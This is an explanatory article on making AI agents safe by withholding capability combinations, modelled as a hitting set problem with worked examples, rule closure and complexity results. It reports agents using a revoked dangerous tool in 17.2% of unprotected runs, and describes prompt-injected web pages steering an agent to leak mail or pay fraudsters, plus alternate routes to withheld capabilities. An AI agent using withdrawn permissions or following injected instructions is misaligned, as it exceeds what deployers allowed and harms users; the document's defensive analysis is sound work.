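# Choosing which capabilities to withhold from an AI agent: the hitting set approach

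## What does it mean to make an agent safe by withholding capabilities?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by searching the web, reading files, sending messages, running programs or paying invoices. Whoever deploys the agent can grant or withhold each of these capabilities separately. Some capabilities are harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, an agent can leak confidential files only if it can both read them and send information out, so withholding either capability prevents the leak.

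A deployer who has a list of such combinations can rule them all out by withholding at least one capability in each. There are usually several ways to do this, some of which leave the agent nearly useless while others barely affect it. In combinatorics, a set that shares at least one member with every set in a given list is called a hitting set. The withheld capabilities form a hitting set for the list of combinations, and the deployer wants the one that leaves the agent most useful.

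### How an agent uses tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) argues that the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether the misbehaviour does damage. For example, a misaligned agent that can only reason may deceive its user, but it cannot delete a database. Stein collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting tools to models. Over that period, tools that change something outside the model, by editing a file, sending an email or placing a trade, rose from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads.

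Withholding a tool is technically simple because the model never runs tools itself. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tool call works. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. An interpreter, which is an ordinary deterministic program, carries out the call, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again, repeating this until the model has a final answer. If a deployer removes a tool from the interpreter, the model can still write the request, but the interpreter will not carry it out, so the deployer does not have to rely on the model's good behaviour.

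### Why a check of each tool misses combinations

Tools that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so inspecting them one at a time is not enough to make an agent safe. In the standard example, given in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026), a file reader and an HTTP client each pass their own check, but together they let an agent read an internal document and post it to an outside server. This kind of leak doesn't require an attacker. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file containing a private key into a new project and then publish the project to GitHub, both at the user's request.

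Many vulnerabilities in AI agents depend on a combination of tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 (83%) needed more than one tool. Its method deliberately looks for chains of tools, so a neutral search would probably find a lower share. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools and found 1,062 that can do at least one of the three things a data leak requires: take in outside content, read private data or send data over a network. Only two can do all three, so an inspector who looks for a single tool that can carry out the whole leak will flag those two and pass the rest.

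In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested skills separately and together. They paired a read-only skill that finds things with a skill that acts on them, and counted a success only when something harmful changed in a mock environment. The success rate was near zero for each skill alone and 33.6% for the pair. They define the risk of a path through several skills as the probability that the agent takes the path multiplied by the probability that the path, once taken, ends in harm. Training and monitoring are meant to reduce one of these probabilities. Withholding a skill that the path needs makes the first probability zero, so the risk from that path is also zero.

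Checking pairs of capabilities is not enough either. Schneider and colleagues describe three tools, one allowed to run in network zones A and B, one in B and C, and one in A and C. Any two of the tools share a zone, but no zone allows all three. Similarly, three capabilities can be dangerous together even when every pair is acceptable, so the list of dangerous combinations has to allow sets of any size.

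### Definitions and the central equivalence

A *capability* is a tool, permission or type of action that a deployer can grant to an agent or withhold from it. Which of these units the deployer uses affects the length of the list of unsafe combinations. In the census by Zhao and colleagues, 487 tools take in outside content, 406 read private data and 190 send data out, so there are about 37.6 million ways to pick one of each. A deployer who treats these three functions as the capabilities can cover all of those combinations with one entry in the list.

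A *hazard* is a set of capabilities that makes a specified harm possible when one agent, or a group of cooperating agents, holds all of them. The harm may not occur every time. In the trials by Xie and colleagues, agents that held both skills did no harm about two thirds of the time. A hazard is *minimal* if removing any one capability leaves a set that is no longer a hazard. Every hazard contains a minimal hazard, because we can keep removing capabilities as long as the remaining set is still a hazard, so the list only needs to include the minimal ones. Some hazards consist of a single capability, which every solution must withhold.

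The *withheld set* X is what the deployer takes away and the *retained set* R is what the agent keeps. R is safe when it contains no hazard. The whole approach rests on one observation:

**R contains no hazard exactly when X is a hitting set for the list of hazards.**

Every capability is in either X or R, but not both, so a hazard h lies wholly inside R exactly when it shares no member with X. Therefore R contains no whole hazard exactly when every hazard has at least one member in X, which is the definition of a hitting set. This proof uses only set theory, so the approach can fail only if the list of hazards is wrong or the agent still has a capability that was supposed to be withheld.

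If every hazard is a pair of capabilities, one can draw capabilities as points and hazards as lines between them. The retained capabilities then form an independent set, which has no line between any two of its points, and the withheld capabilities form a node cover, which touches every line. *Oscillator Formulations of Many NP Problems* (2025) records the older result that the complement of an independent set is a node cover. Other fields use the general version, in which the sets to hit can be any size. *Trust a Few* (2026) studies the weakest assumptions under which a security protocol holds. It finds that the minimal ways to stop every minimal attack are minimal hitting sets, and traces the combinatorics to Reiter's theory of diagnosis. In that theory, the sets to hit are groups of components that cannot all be working, given how a machine behaves, and a minimal hitting set is a candidate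 explanation of the fault. Safety engineers use the same pair of ideas in fault trees, where a minimal cut set, a minimal collection of basic failures that together cause the accident, corresponds to a minimal hazard.

### The integer program

To look for the cheapest hitting set, give each capability v a cost w(v), the value lost by withholding it, and a variable x(v) that equals 1 if the deployer withholds v and 0 if the agent keeps it. The problem is then:

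- minimise the sum of w(v)·x(v) over all capabilities v,
- subject to: for every hazard h, the sum of x(v) over the members v of h is at least 1,
- with each x(v) equal to 0 or 1.

Each constraint represents one hazard and requires withholding at least one of the capabilities that make it up. The formula gives each capability a single weight for the usefulness lost by withholding it, then adds up the weights of the withheld capabilities. This is a simplification because two capabilities may serve the same task.

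### The six-capability example

One example is an invented office agent with six capabilities. The costs and hazards are also made up for the calculation.

| Capability | What it allows | Cost of withholding | Hazards it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | read web pages | 10 | 1, 2, 5 |
| M | read the company's mail | 9 | 1 |
| E | send email | 5 | 1, 3 |
| P | make payments | 2 | 2 |
| S | run commands in a shell | 3 | 4, 5 |
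| K | read stored credentials | 2 | 3, 4 |

The five hazards are:

1. {W, M, E}: a web page carries hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying private mail to a stranger.
2. {W, P}: a web page talks the agent into a payment.
3. {K, E}: passwords leave by email.
4. {S, K}: the agent uses a password in the shell to log in to a system it has no business in.
5. {W, S}: the agent downloads a program and runs it.

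The program for this agent minimises 10x(W) + 9x(M) + 5x(E) + 2x(P) + 3x(S) + 2x(K) subject to five constraints. The first is x(W) + x(M) + x(E) ≥ 1, and the others follow the same pattern.

It is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose first that the deployer withholds W. That takes care of hazards 1, 2 and 5 and leaves {K, E} and {S, K}. Withholding K hits both. Otherwise E and S must both go. Now suppose instead that the agent keeps W. Then P has to go because of hazard 2 and S because of hazard 5, and S also takes care of hazard 4. What remains is {M, E}, the rest of hazard 1, together with {K, E}. Withholding E hits both, and without E the deployer has to withhold M and K. This gives four hitting sets from which no member can return:

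| Withheld set | Number withheld | Cost | Retained set |
|---|---|---|---|
| {P, S, E} | 3 | 10 | {W, M, K} |
| {W, K} | 2 | 12 | {M, E, P, S} |
| {P, S, M, K} | 4 | 16 | {W, E} |
| {W, E, S} | 3 | 18 | {M, P, K} |

All four hitting sets are *minimal*, meaning that restoring any one capability would give the agent everything some hazard requires. Only {P, S, E} is *minimum* in cost. The difference matters in practice because administrators naturally test for minimality. Someone who withholds W, E and S, then tries to restore each in turn, finds that none can go back and may conclude that nothing is being wasted. But that set has a total cost of 18, while {P, S, E} prevents the same hazards at a cost of 10. When all costs are positive, a minimum-cost hitting set is always minimal, since dropping an unnecessary member lowers the total, but a minimal set can have a cost far above the minimum.

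Withholding as few capabilities as possible gives yet another answer, {W, K}. No single capability hits all five hazards, because {W, P} and {K, E} have no member in common, and {W, K} is the only pair that does. It would be the best choice if every capability were equally valuable. At the stated values, withholding {W, K} loses two more units than withholding {P, S, E}, because it gives up web access, the agent's most valuable capability, to keep three capabilities worth at most 5 each.

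Of the 64 sets of capabilities that the agent might keep, 25 are safe. The union of two safe sets can be unsafe. For example, {W, M, K} and {M, E, P, S} are both safe, but their union is the full set of six, which contains every hazard. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves the general point with the smallest possible case, two capabilities that are harmless apart but together enable a forbidden one. Spera also concludes that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain a minimal hazard. If two office agents can pass each other messages and files, the deployer therefore has to consider their combined capabilities when choosing what to withhold.

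### The same problem as set cover

Much of what mathematicians know about hitting sets is published under the name *set cover*. The set cover problem starts with a collection of items and a number of weighted sets, and the goal is to choose sets that together include every item at the lowest total weight. *Oscillator Formulations of Many NP Problems* shows how to translate between the two problems by exchanging the roles of elements and sets. Each hazard becomes an item, and each capability becomes the set of hazards it belongs to.

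The last column of the first table above shows this translation. W becomes {1, 2, 5} and K becomes {3, 4}, so withholding W and K covers all the numbers from 1 to 5. P, S and E become {2}, {4, 5} and {1, 3}, which together also cover all five numbers. Costs carry over unchanged. *Optimal Distributed Covering Algorithms* (2019) explains the weighted case in terms of hypergraphs, where a hazard is a "hyperedge" joining any number of points and a hitting set is a "vertex cover". An algorithm or hardness result for any of these problems applies to all of them.

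"Hitting set" has two definitions that are easy to confuse. *Standard Quadratic Formulations of Many NP Problems* (2026) points out that the hitting set in Karp's classic list of hard problems must meet each set in *exactly* one element, while Garey and Johnson's later version requires at least one. The later version is the right one for safety, because breaking a hazard twice does no harm. Karp's condition would rule out {W, E, S} for removing two members of {W, M, E}, which doesn't matter to a deployer.

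### What the guarantee assumes

The equivalence applies to a real agent only under three assumptions. The first is that the list is complete, since a hitting set doesn't protect against a hazard missing from the list.

The agent must also actually lose the withheld capability. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) measured what happens when a permission is withdrawn but nothing enforces the withdrawal. The experiment gave agents running on nine different models a decoy shell and other decoy tools, and let the agents' memory return a policy that was no longer in force. In 62 of 360 runs without any defence (17.2%), the agent used the dangerous tool. A guardrail at the tool boundary refused shell commands in nine of 360 runs, and no agent got past a refusal, although the rule missed actions that it did not class as dangerous. This kind of enforcement works only for what it covers, so it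 has to cover every route to the capability. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with the right access token. Removing only the Drive tool leaves the other two routes open. The deployer also has to take K away early enough, because an agent that has already read a password will still have it afterwards.

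Users can also undo the enforcement. Adam and colleagues expect them to switch off blanket restrictions, such as a sandbox without network access, as soon as these obstruct their work. If they are right, withholding capabilities that users need makes the restrictions less likely to stay in place, so even someone who cares only about safety has a reason to limit the loss of usefulness.

The last assumption is that taking a capability away never creates a hazard. In Spera's framework, it is a theorem that every subset of a safe set is safe, because the rules have only positive conditions. This means that a harm becomes reachable when certain capabilities are present, never because one is absent. That seems a fair description of web access or payments, but it fails for capabilities that work as safeguards.

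A coding agent might be able to run shell commands, read customer records and copy files to off-site storage as a backup. Reading records and copying files off-site together make a leak possible, so the pair is listed as dangerous. The backup completes no task of its own, so the program counts its loss as small and withholds it. The agent can still delete files through its shell, but a mistaken deletion is now permanent. An audit log can be withheld for the same reason. If the log contains account numbers and the agent can also send email, the pair looks like a leak, but without the log nobody will notice the agent's wrong payments. A channel for asking a human also looks dangerous because it carries information out, but without it the agent has to guess whether an odd invoice is genuine.

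These cases have a common cause. Safeguards move or store information, so they appear in hazards, and they produce little output, so withholding them seems to lose little. A deployer trying to minimise the loss will tend to withhold them.

The deployer can add the missing condition to the integer program as the constraint x(backup) ≤ x(shell), which allows withholding the backup only if the shell is withheld too. The program is then no longer a hitting set problem, and withholding an additional capability can now make a safe choice unsafe. A cruder repair keeps the hitting set form by fixing x(v) = 0 for every safeguard v, so the deployer must break each hazard by withholding one of its other members. In the coding example, the agent then loses access to customer records. If two safeguards form a hazard by themselves, the program has no solution.

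## How are dangerous combinations derived from what each capability makes possible?

The office agent example started with a list of five hazards, but a real deployer has to work out the list. They can't inspect every combination, since even 20 capabilities have more than a million subsets. They can more easily write down what each capability, or each small group of capabilities, makes possible. A program can then chain these rules together to find the combinations that lead to harm.

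### Rules and closure

A rule has one or more premises and a conclusion. It means that an agent with all of the premises can obtain the conclusion, which may be another capability, an intermediate step or a harm. Seven rules describe the office agent, where I stands for "the agent reads instructions written by a stranger":

1. S → W: a shell can download web pages.
2. W → I: web pages can contain a stranger's instructions.
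3. I + M + E → private mail reaches a stranger.
4. I + P → the agent pays a fraudster.
5. K + E → passwords leave by email.
6. S + K → the agent logs in to a system it has no business in.
7. W + S → the agent runs a downloaded program.

Rules 2 to 7 produce the five hazards of the original list. Rule 1 is new, and it is realistic because most shells include a program that fetches web pages. The deployer can grant or withhold the six capabilities but not I or the harms, which arise only through the rules.

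The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can reach from A. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains A and the conclusion of every rule whose premises it contains. An algorithm can compute it by starting with A and repeatedly adding the conclusion of every rule whose premises are all in the set, until there is nothing new to add.

Suppose the deployer withholds W and K, which was the smallest hitting set for the original list. The agent keeps M, E, P and S. Without rule 1, none of the rules applies to these four, so the closure is just {M, E, P, S} and the agent is safe. With rule 1, the computation goes as follows:

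| Round | Rules that apply | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | W |
| 2 | 2 and 7 | I; a downloaded program runs |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | private mail leaks; a fraudster is paid |
| 4 | none | nothing, so the computation stops |

The agent has recovered web access through the shell, and three of the five harms are within its reach.

A program can compute the closure faster by giving each rule a counter instead of rereading every rule in each round. The counter starts at the rule's number of premises. Whenever the agent reaches a new item, the program subtracts one from the counter of every rule that has the item as a premise, and when a counter reaches zero, it adds that rule's conclusion. Because the program counts each premise at most once, it runs in O(n + mk) time, where n is the number of items, m the number of rules and k the largest number of premises in a rule (Spera, 2026, *Capability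 Safety as Datalog*). Even for thousands of tools, computing one closure takes a fraction of a second.

The program can also record which rule added each item, so that a reviewer has a short proof for every hazard. In the example above, the proof that mail can leak is "rule 1, rule 2, rule 3", and a reviewer who doubts it can check whether the shell can download web pages.

### From closure to a list of hazards

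In Spera's framework, published in March 2026, a set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Adding a capability never removes anything from the closure, so every subset of a safe set is also safe.

Spera's smallest case of two safe sets with an unsafe union has three items: u1, u2 and a forbidden f. Its only rule is u1 + u2 → f, so u1 and u2 together lead to f, but neither does alone.

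The union is unsafe only because the rule has two premises. If every rule had only one, each chain of rules would start from a single capability, and the closure of a union would be the union of the closures. A set could then be unsafe only if one of its members was unsafe alone, so inspecting tools one at a time would be enough and there would be no need for a list of combinations.

The minimal unsafe sets are the minimal hazards defined earlier, so the deployer must withhold a hitting set, which includes at least one capability from each. Here the hazards are derived from rules instead of assumed.

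Rule 1 changes the office agent's list of hazards. S leads to W, and W and S together let the agent run a downloaded program, so {S} is now a hazard by itself. It replaces {S, K} and {W, S}, which are no longer minimal. The new list is {S}, {W, M, E}, {W, P} and {K, E}. The lowest-cost repair is still {P, S, E}, at a cost of 10, because it already withheld the shell. {W, K}, the smallest repair for the old list, no longer works because it leaves the agent with S, and withholding S as well raises its cost from 12 to 15. A deployer who had chosen {W, K} without applying rule 1 would have left the agent unsafe.

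The same list works for the pooled capabilities of a group of agents. A safe group needs a new check when an agent joins, but not when one leaves. The check has to include anything earlier members left behind. For example, an agent with access to stored credentials might write a password into a shared file and leave. An agent that can send email and joins later could then email the password out, even though the two were never in the group together.

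### Withholding a capability and disabling it

Withholding a capability at the start is different from disabling it, as the shell example shows. If the deployer only withholds W, the agent may still derive it. To disable W, the deployer must also block every route to it, for example by cutting the shell off from the network. Formally, this means removing W from the starting set and deleting every rule whose conclusion is W.

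A list computed from closures already allows for capabilities being derived again, which is why {S} appears on it. The danger is that someone writes the list by hand from the rules that mention a harm. This seems to have happened in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, where Spera (2026) applies the framework to a telecoms company's customer-service agents. Four of the twelve capabilities matter here: classifying a customer's request, looking up the customer's record, reading billing history and reading payment details. The relevant rules are:

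- classify → billing history
- classify + look up → payment details
- billing history + payment details → export of account data in bulk, which is forbidden

Spera gives two minimal unsafe sets. One is the pair {billing history, payment details}, and the other is the single capability of modifying payments, which is forbidden on its own. In the worked session, a payment agent tries to join a group that can read billing history. The check blocks the agent because it and the group would together have both capabilities in the first set. The repair removes payment details from the agent's capabilities and lets it join with only classification and customer lookup.

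This doesn't work under the paper's own rules. Classification leads to billing history. Together with lookup, it also leads back to payment details, and the group can again export the data. So {classify, look up} and {classify, payment details} are both minimal unsafe sets, but neither is on the list. At an earlier step of the session, Spera computes a closure that contains both billing history and payment details, and marks it safe. The check compared the list with the capabilities the agents had been granted, which is enough only when the list is complete.

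With the missing sets added, the pairs to hit are {billing history, payment details}, {payment details, classify} and {classify, look up}. No single capability is in all three, so the deployer must withhold at least two, such as payment details and lookup. Disabling payment details alone would be enough, because the export needs it and the agent could not regain it through any rule. Disabling can therefore leave the agent more useful than withholding does, but only if the deployer can find and close every route to the disabled capability.

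When the deployer can disable capabilities, each set to hit now contains everything used in one derivation of a harm, including capabilities gained on the way. The deployer has to disable at least one item in every set. This is still a hitting set problem, but the sets are larger, so the deployer has more choices in each.

### How often capabilities depend on each other

Rules with several premises matter in practice because tools often need each other. Spera examined 900 recorded runs of agents using several tools and found such a joint requirement, called a conjunctive dependency, in 42.6% of them (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The runs came from two public benchmarks. The dependency appeared in 47.4% of the 500 runs from ToolBench, which covers calls to real online services, and in 36.5% of the 400 runs from TaskBench, which breaks tasks into steps.

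A program did most of the labelling. It counted a run as conjunctive if a group of capabilities in the run together led to a result that no chain of one-premise rules could reach. For TaskBench, Spera could use the benchmark's own dependency labels. For ToolBench, two people labelled a tenth of the runs by hand and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement suggests that they had a clear idea of what they were looking for, but it doesn't show how often the program was right across the other runs. Spera acknowledges that the program may have counted too many dependencies or too few. A planned replication on two further benchmarks had no results yet.

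A joint dependency can also be harmless. In one of Spera's examples, a travel agent needs the results of three separate searches before it can optimise the price of a trip. The 42.6% figure means that rules with one premise would misdescribe a large share of ordinary agent work, but it doesn't measure how many combinations are dangerous. Someone still has to decide which conclusions to forbid.

Another way to find dangerous combinations is to measure them. *Unsafe Only in Combination*, presented at ICML in 2026, turned existing security tests for agents into matched variants that differ in which risky ingredients they contain. From these it estimated how much more dangerous untrusted content, private data and an outgoing channel are together than their separate risks would suggest. A defence built on the estimates, which changes unsafe tool calls with as little disruption as possible, cut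 the success rate of attacks from 27.03% to 1.18%. Measurement can reveal combinations that nobody thought to write a rule for, and it shows how serious each one is. But it covers only combinations that somebody tested, whereas rules also apply to tools that have never been used together.

### Updating the analysis when the rules change

Deployers often add and remove tools, and each change can add or delete rules. Spera proves that the framework is equivalent to the simplest form of Datalog, a database query language built from if-then rules. The translation works in both directions and preserves closures, safe sets and minimal unsafe sets. Forward chaining with rules of this kind is decades old, so the main benefit is access to existing database methods.

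One of them, called delete and rederive, updates a set of conclusions without starting again. Suppose the deployer blocks the shell's network access, which deletes rule 1. The method first deletes everything that depended on the rule, namely W, I and the harms that followed from them. It then restores whatever the agent can still obtain another way, such as W if the deployer has granted web access directly. Adding a rule is simpler. If the agent can't obtain all of the rule's premises, the closure stays the same.

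The saving is small for a plain safety check, since recomputing the whole closure is already fast. It matters more for a larger report that Spera proposes, which needs many closures because it also computes what each capability the agent does not yet have would unlock.

Keeping the list of minimal hazards up to date is harder than keeping one closure up to date, because a new rule may create a hazard among capabilities the agent might receive later without changing what it can do now. For example, if the office agent has neither S nor W, adding rule 1 leaves its closure unchanged but makes {S} a hazard. A deployer who checked only the current closure would miss this and could later give the agent a shell, relying on the old list.

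### Is it hard to check a minimal hazard?

Two theorems in Spera's framework fail, and both matter to anyone who wants to use it. One states that confirming that a set B is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. If that were true, no efficient method would exist unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve (P = NP), which most computer scientists doubt.

But there is an easy method:

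- Compute the closure of B and confirm that it contains a harm.
- For each member b, compute the closure of B without b and confirm that it contains none.

Removing one member at a time is enough, because every smaller subset of B lies inside one of the resulting sets, and every subset of a safe set is safe. The method takes |B| + 1 closures, where |B| is the number of members in B, so {W, M, E} takes four. Each closure takes linear time, so the problem is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

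The proof goes wrong because it starts from a problem that can be solved in polynomial time, deciding whether a given set is a minimal transversal (another name for a minimal hitting set). To solve it, one checks that the given set meets every set in the list and that, for each of its members, some set in the list contains that member and none of the others. Spera takes the problem to be coNP-complete, citing 1995 work by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob.

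In *Hypergraph Transversal Computation and Related Problems in Logic and AI*, Eiter and Gottlob describe a different problem, that of deciding whether one list of sets consists of all the minimal transversals of another. The difficulty is in knowing that no transversal is missing from the list. Even this problem is probably not coNP-complete, because Fredman and Khachiyan found an algorithm in 1996 whose running time grows only slightly faster than any polynomial. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is a long-standing open question, according to Mary's *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension* (2024, last revised January 2026).

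When hazards come from rules, checking that the list is complete can be harder still. We can see this by turning a logic puzzle into a set of capabilities. Take a formula that consists of several clauses, each of which requires at least one of some variables to be true or false. For every variable i, create one capability a(i) for "true" and another b(i) for "false". Then add these rules:

- Each capability leads to an intermediate step for every clause that it satisfies.
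- All the clause steps together lead to the harm.
- For every i, a(i) and b(i) together also lead to the harm.

The pairs {a(i), b(i)} are hazards obvious from the rules, and they are minimal unless a single capability satisfies every clause, in which case the puzzle is trivial. Any other minimal hazard would have to satisfy every clause without containing both capabilities for any variable, which would make it a solution to the formula. So the list of pairs is complete exactly when the formula has no solution, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

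A deployer can quickly check that a listed hazard is real, but there is in general no comparably quick way to check that the list has no gaps, even when every rule is known and correct.

### Does each added capability matter less?

In the other theorem, Spera states that the number of items new capabilities add to the closure is *submodular*, or has diminishing returns: a capability adds at most as much to a set as to any of its subsets. If this held, a greedy method that always adds the capability with the largest immediate gain would reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total for a given number of additions.

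The three-item example contradicts it, because the returns increase. Adding u2 to an empty set enlarges the closure by one item, u2 itself, while adding it after u1 enlarges the closure by two, u2 and f.

The greedy guarantee fails with it, and the loss can be large. Suppose u1 and u2 together unlock 100 further items, d1 and d2 each unlock one, and only two additions are allowed. The greedy method picks d1 first because it adds two items, while u1 adds only itself. It then picks d2 for the same reason and ends with four items, whereas choosing u1 and u2 would have given 102. If u1 and u2 together unlock more items, the greedy method's share of the best possible total can be made as close to zero as one likes.

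Spera relies on the same guarantee to argue that a customer-service agent can choose which offers to present by always taking the most productive one next, so that argument fails too. The error also matters for safety. If a deployer ranks new tools by how much each would add to an agent's reach, two tools that are dangerous only together would both rank near the bottom. The greedy method for choosing what to *withhold* is unaffected, because it counts the hazards each capability hits, and that count does have diminishing returns.

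### When the list is far longer than the rules

A short set of rules can produce a long list of hazards. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the agent has two interchangeable tools for each, such as two ways to read a file and two ways to send a message. Twenty rules specify which step each tool can perform, and one more specifies that all ten steps together cause the harm. A minimal hazard contains one tool for each step, so 20 capabilities and 21 rules give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal hazards. With three tools for each step, there would be 59,049.

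Withholding both tools in any one pair breaks all 1,024 hazards, because it makes that step impossible. An agent that keeps at least one tool from every pair still has a hazard, so the ten pairs are the only minimal hitting sets. The deployer can add up the loss from withholding the two tools in each pair and choose the pair with the smallest total.

Treating the functions in Zhao and colleagues' census as the capabilities shortened that list in the same way. Rules do this automatically because each function appears in them as an intermediate step. However, two tools are interchangeable only if they support the same steps in every rule. For example, a browser and a file reader may both bring in a document, but only the browser can also send one out.

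Although a long list of hazards may leave only a few repairs to compare, a short list may leave many. If each of the ten pairs is itself a hazard, the list has only ten entries, but the deployer has to choose one tool from each pair to withhold, which gives 1,024 minimal hitting sets.

Researchers in automated reasoning ran into the same combinatorial explosion when they tried to explain why a conclusion follows from a body of knowledge. An explanation is a minimal set of statements sufficient for the conclusion, just as a minimal hazard is a minimal set of capabilities sufficient for the harm. *On the Complexity of Axiom Pinpointing in the EL Family* restates the known results that one conclusion can have exponentially many explanations and that deciding whether it has one below a given size is NP-complete. The problem becomes harder when some statements must always be present. The deployer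 faces this harder version, because the rules are fixed and only the capabilities vary.

Writing out every minimal hazard is therefore sometimes impossible and often wasteful. A program can instead keep the rules and generate hazards only as needed, but leaving hazards implicit in the rules can make it harder to find the repair that gives up the least.

### The precedent in network security

Network security researchers faced the same problem more than two decades earlier. An intruder rarely takes over a network in one step. For example, a flaw in one server gives the intruder access to a machine, that machine has trusted access to another, and a second flaw there gives the intruder full control. An attack graph maps all such sequences, and every path through it ends at the intruder's goal.

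In 2002 Somesh Jha, Oleg Sheyner and Jeannette Wing generated attack graphs automatically with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. They then looked for the smallest set of attacker steps a defender could block to cut off every path to the goal. Each path is a set of steps, and the defender must block at least one step in each path, so the answer is a smallest hitting set.

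Their defender removes steps, for example by repairing a flaw, whereas a deployer who withholds a capability removes something the steps depend on. Withholding the shell from the office agent means losing everything useful the shell does. Blocking only the shell's downloads deletes rule 1 and no other rule, so the agent can still run commands, and {S} is no longer a hazard by itself. The pairs {S, K} and {W, S} then return to the list, and the deployer has to break them some other way.

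## How hard is it to find the cheapest set to withhold?

The office agent's problem was small enough to solve by hand. For long lists of hazards, no known method finds the cheapest withheld set quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is hard even when every hazard involves only two capabilities.

### Why pairs of capabilities are already hard

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, and the question here is whether some withheld set hits every hazard and stays within a given budget. Such a set is itself a short proof that the answer is yes, because anyone can add up its cost and check that it hits every hazard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

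A question in NP is *NP-complete* if a program can translate every other question in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete question would therefore give a fast method for every question in NP, and P would equal NP.

Vertex cover, one of the 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972, asks whether a graph has k points that together touch every line. If points are capabilities and lines are hazards, as before, this is a withholding problem with a budget of k and a cost of 1 for each capability. A deployer could face any set of hazards like this, because one rule of the form u + v → harm for each line produces exactly those hazards. So a method that solved every withholding problem quickly would also solve vertex cover quickly.

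A translation from logic puzzles shows where the difficulty comes from. In the puzzle 3-SAT, every clause offers three ways to satisfy it, each of which makes some variable true or false. The standard translation creates:

- for every variable i, a capability a(i) for "true" and b(i) for "false", which form a hazard together
- for every clause, three capabilities, one for each way to satisfy it, any two of which form a hazard
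- for each of these three, one more hazard that pairs it with the a(i) or b(i) it refers to.

With n variables and c clauses, the deployer must withhold at least one capability for each variable and two for each clause, so at least n + 2c in total. Suppose a set of exactly this size works. The agent then keeps one of the three capabilities for each clause, so the deployer must have withheld the a(i) or b(i) paired with it. Setting variable i to true if a(i) is withheld and false if b(i) is withheld therefore satisfies every clause. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives a set of this size that works, so finding out whether withholding n + 2c capabilities is enough means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

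Only the yes answers are sure to have short proofs. A deployer can show an auditor within a minute that withholding {P, S, E} makes the office agent safe at a cost of 10. For a long list, there may be no comparably short proof that no cheaper set is enough.

### When a minimum cut gives the answer

The difficulty depends on rules with at least two premises. If every rule has one premise, the minimal hazards are all single capabilities, so the deployer has a choice only if they can disable capabilities instead of withholding them. Each derivation of a harm is then a path that starts at a granted capability, and the deployer must disable at least one item on every path.

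This is the minimum cut problem, which algorithms solve in polynomial time. We can picture water flowing along the paths from the granted capabilities to the harms, with each item letting through at most as much water as it costs to disable. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved in 1956 that the largest possible flow equals the cost of the cheapest cut. An algorithm can find both without listing the paths, which may be exponentially many, and the flow proves that no cut is cheaper.

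Suppose the office agent's deployer decides that reading a stranger's instructions, I, is unacceptable on its own. The relevant rules are S → W and W → I, plus a new rule M → I, because strangers also send mail. If the deployer can only withhold capabilities, it must withhold S, W and M, at a total cost of 22. Disabling W and M instead costs 19, assuming that the cost of W includes cutting the shell off from the network, and the agent keeps the rest of the shell. The largest flow sends 10 units through W and 9 through M, so no cut costs less than 19.

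Minimum cut also finds the cheapest set to withhold for some lists of dangerous pairs. Suppose every hazard combines a tool that reads private data with a tool that sends data out. If the network connects each reader to each sender it is dangerous with, the cheapest cut gives the cheapest set to withhold. When every reader is dangerous with every sender, that set is the cheaper of the two groups. The method is more useful when some pairs are harmless, for example because one sender can reach only colleagues. It fails for the 3-SAT construction because the three capabilities of a clause are all dangerous with each other, so any division into two groups leaves a dangerous pair within one group.

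The items on the paths must also have separate costs. In the attack graphs of Jha, Sheyner and Wing, the same type of attack can appear as a step in many places, and blocking it removes all those steps at once. They proved that finding the fewest types to block is NP-complete.

### How close can a fast algorithm get?

A deployer who can't find the cheapest set might accept one whose cost is within a guaranteed factor of the minimum. For m hazards of any size, a simple greedy algorithm guarantees a factor of about ln m. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee (1 − ε) ln m for any fixed ε > 0, unless every problem in NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. Irit Dinur and David Steurer later proved the same limit assuming only P ≠ NP. With 1,000 hazards, ln m is 6.9, so the best general guarantee allows a cost almost seven times the minimum.

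The guarantee is better when hazards are small. If each hazard has at most d members, simple algorithms achieve a factor of d. In 2003 Dinur, Venkatesan Guruswami, Subhash Khot and Oded Regev proved that guaranteeing a factor of d − 1 − ε is NP-hard when d is at least three. Khot and Regev raised the limit to d − ε, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture.

A unique game consists of variables that each take one of a fixed number of values, and constraints that each link two variables. Each constraint matches the values one to one, so choosing a value for one variable determines the value of the other. If some choice of values meets all the constraints, an algorithm can find it easily by trying each value for one variable and following the links. But Khot conjectured in 2002 that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell games in which almost all constraints can hold at once from games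 in which almost none can.

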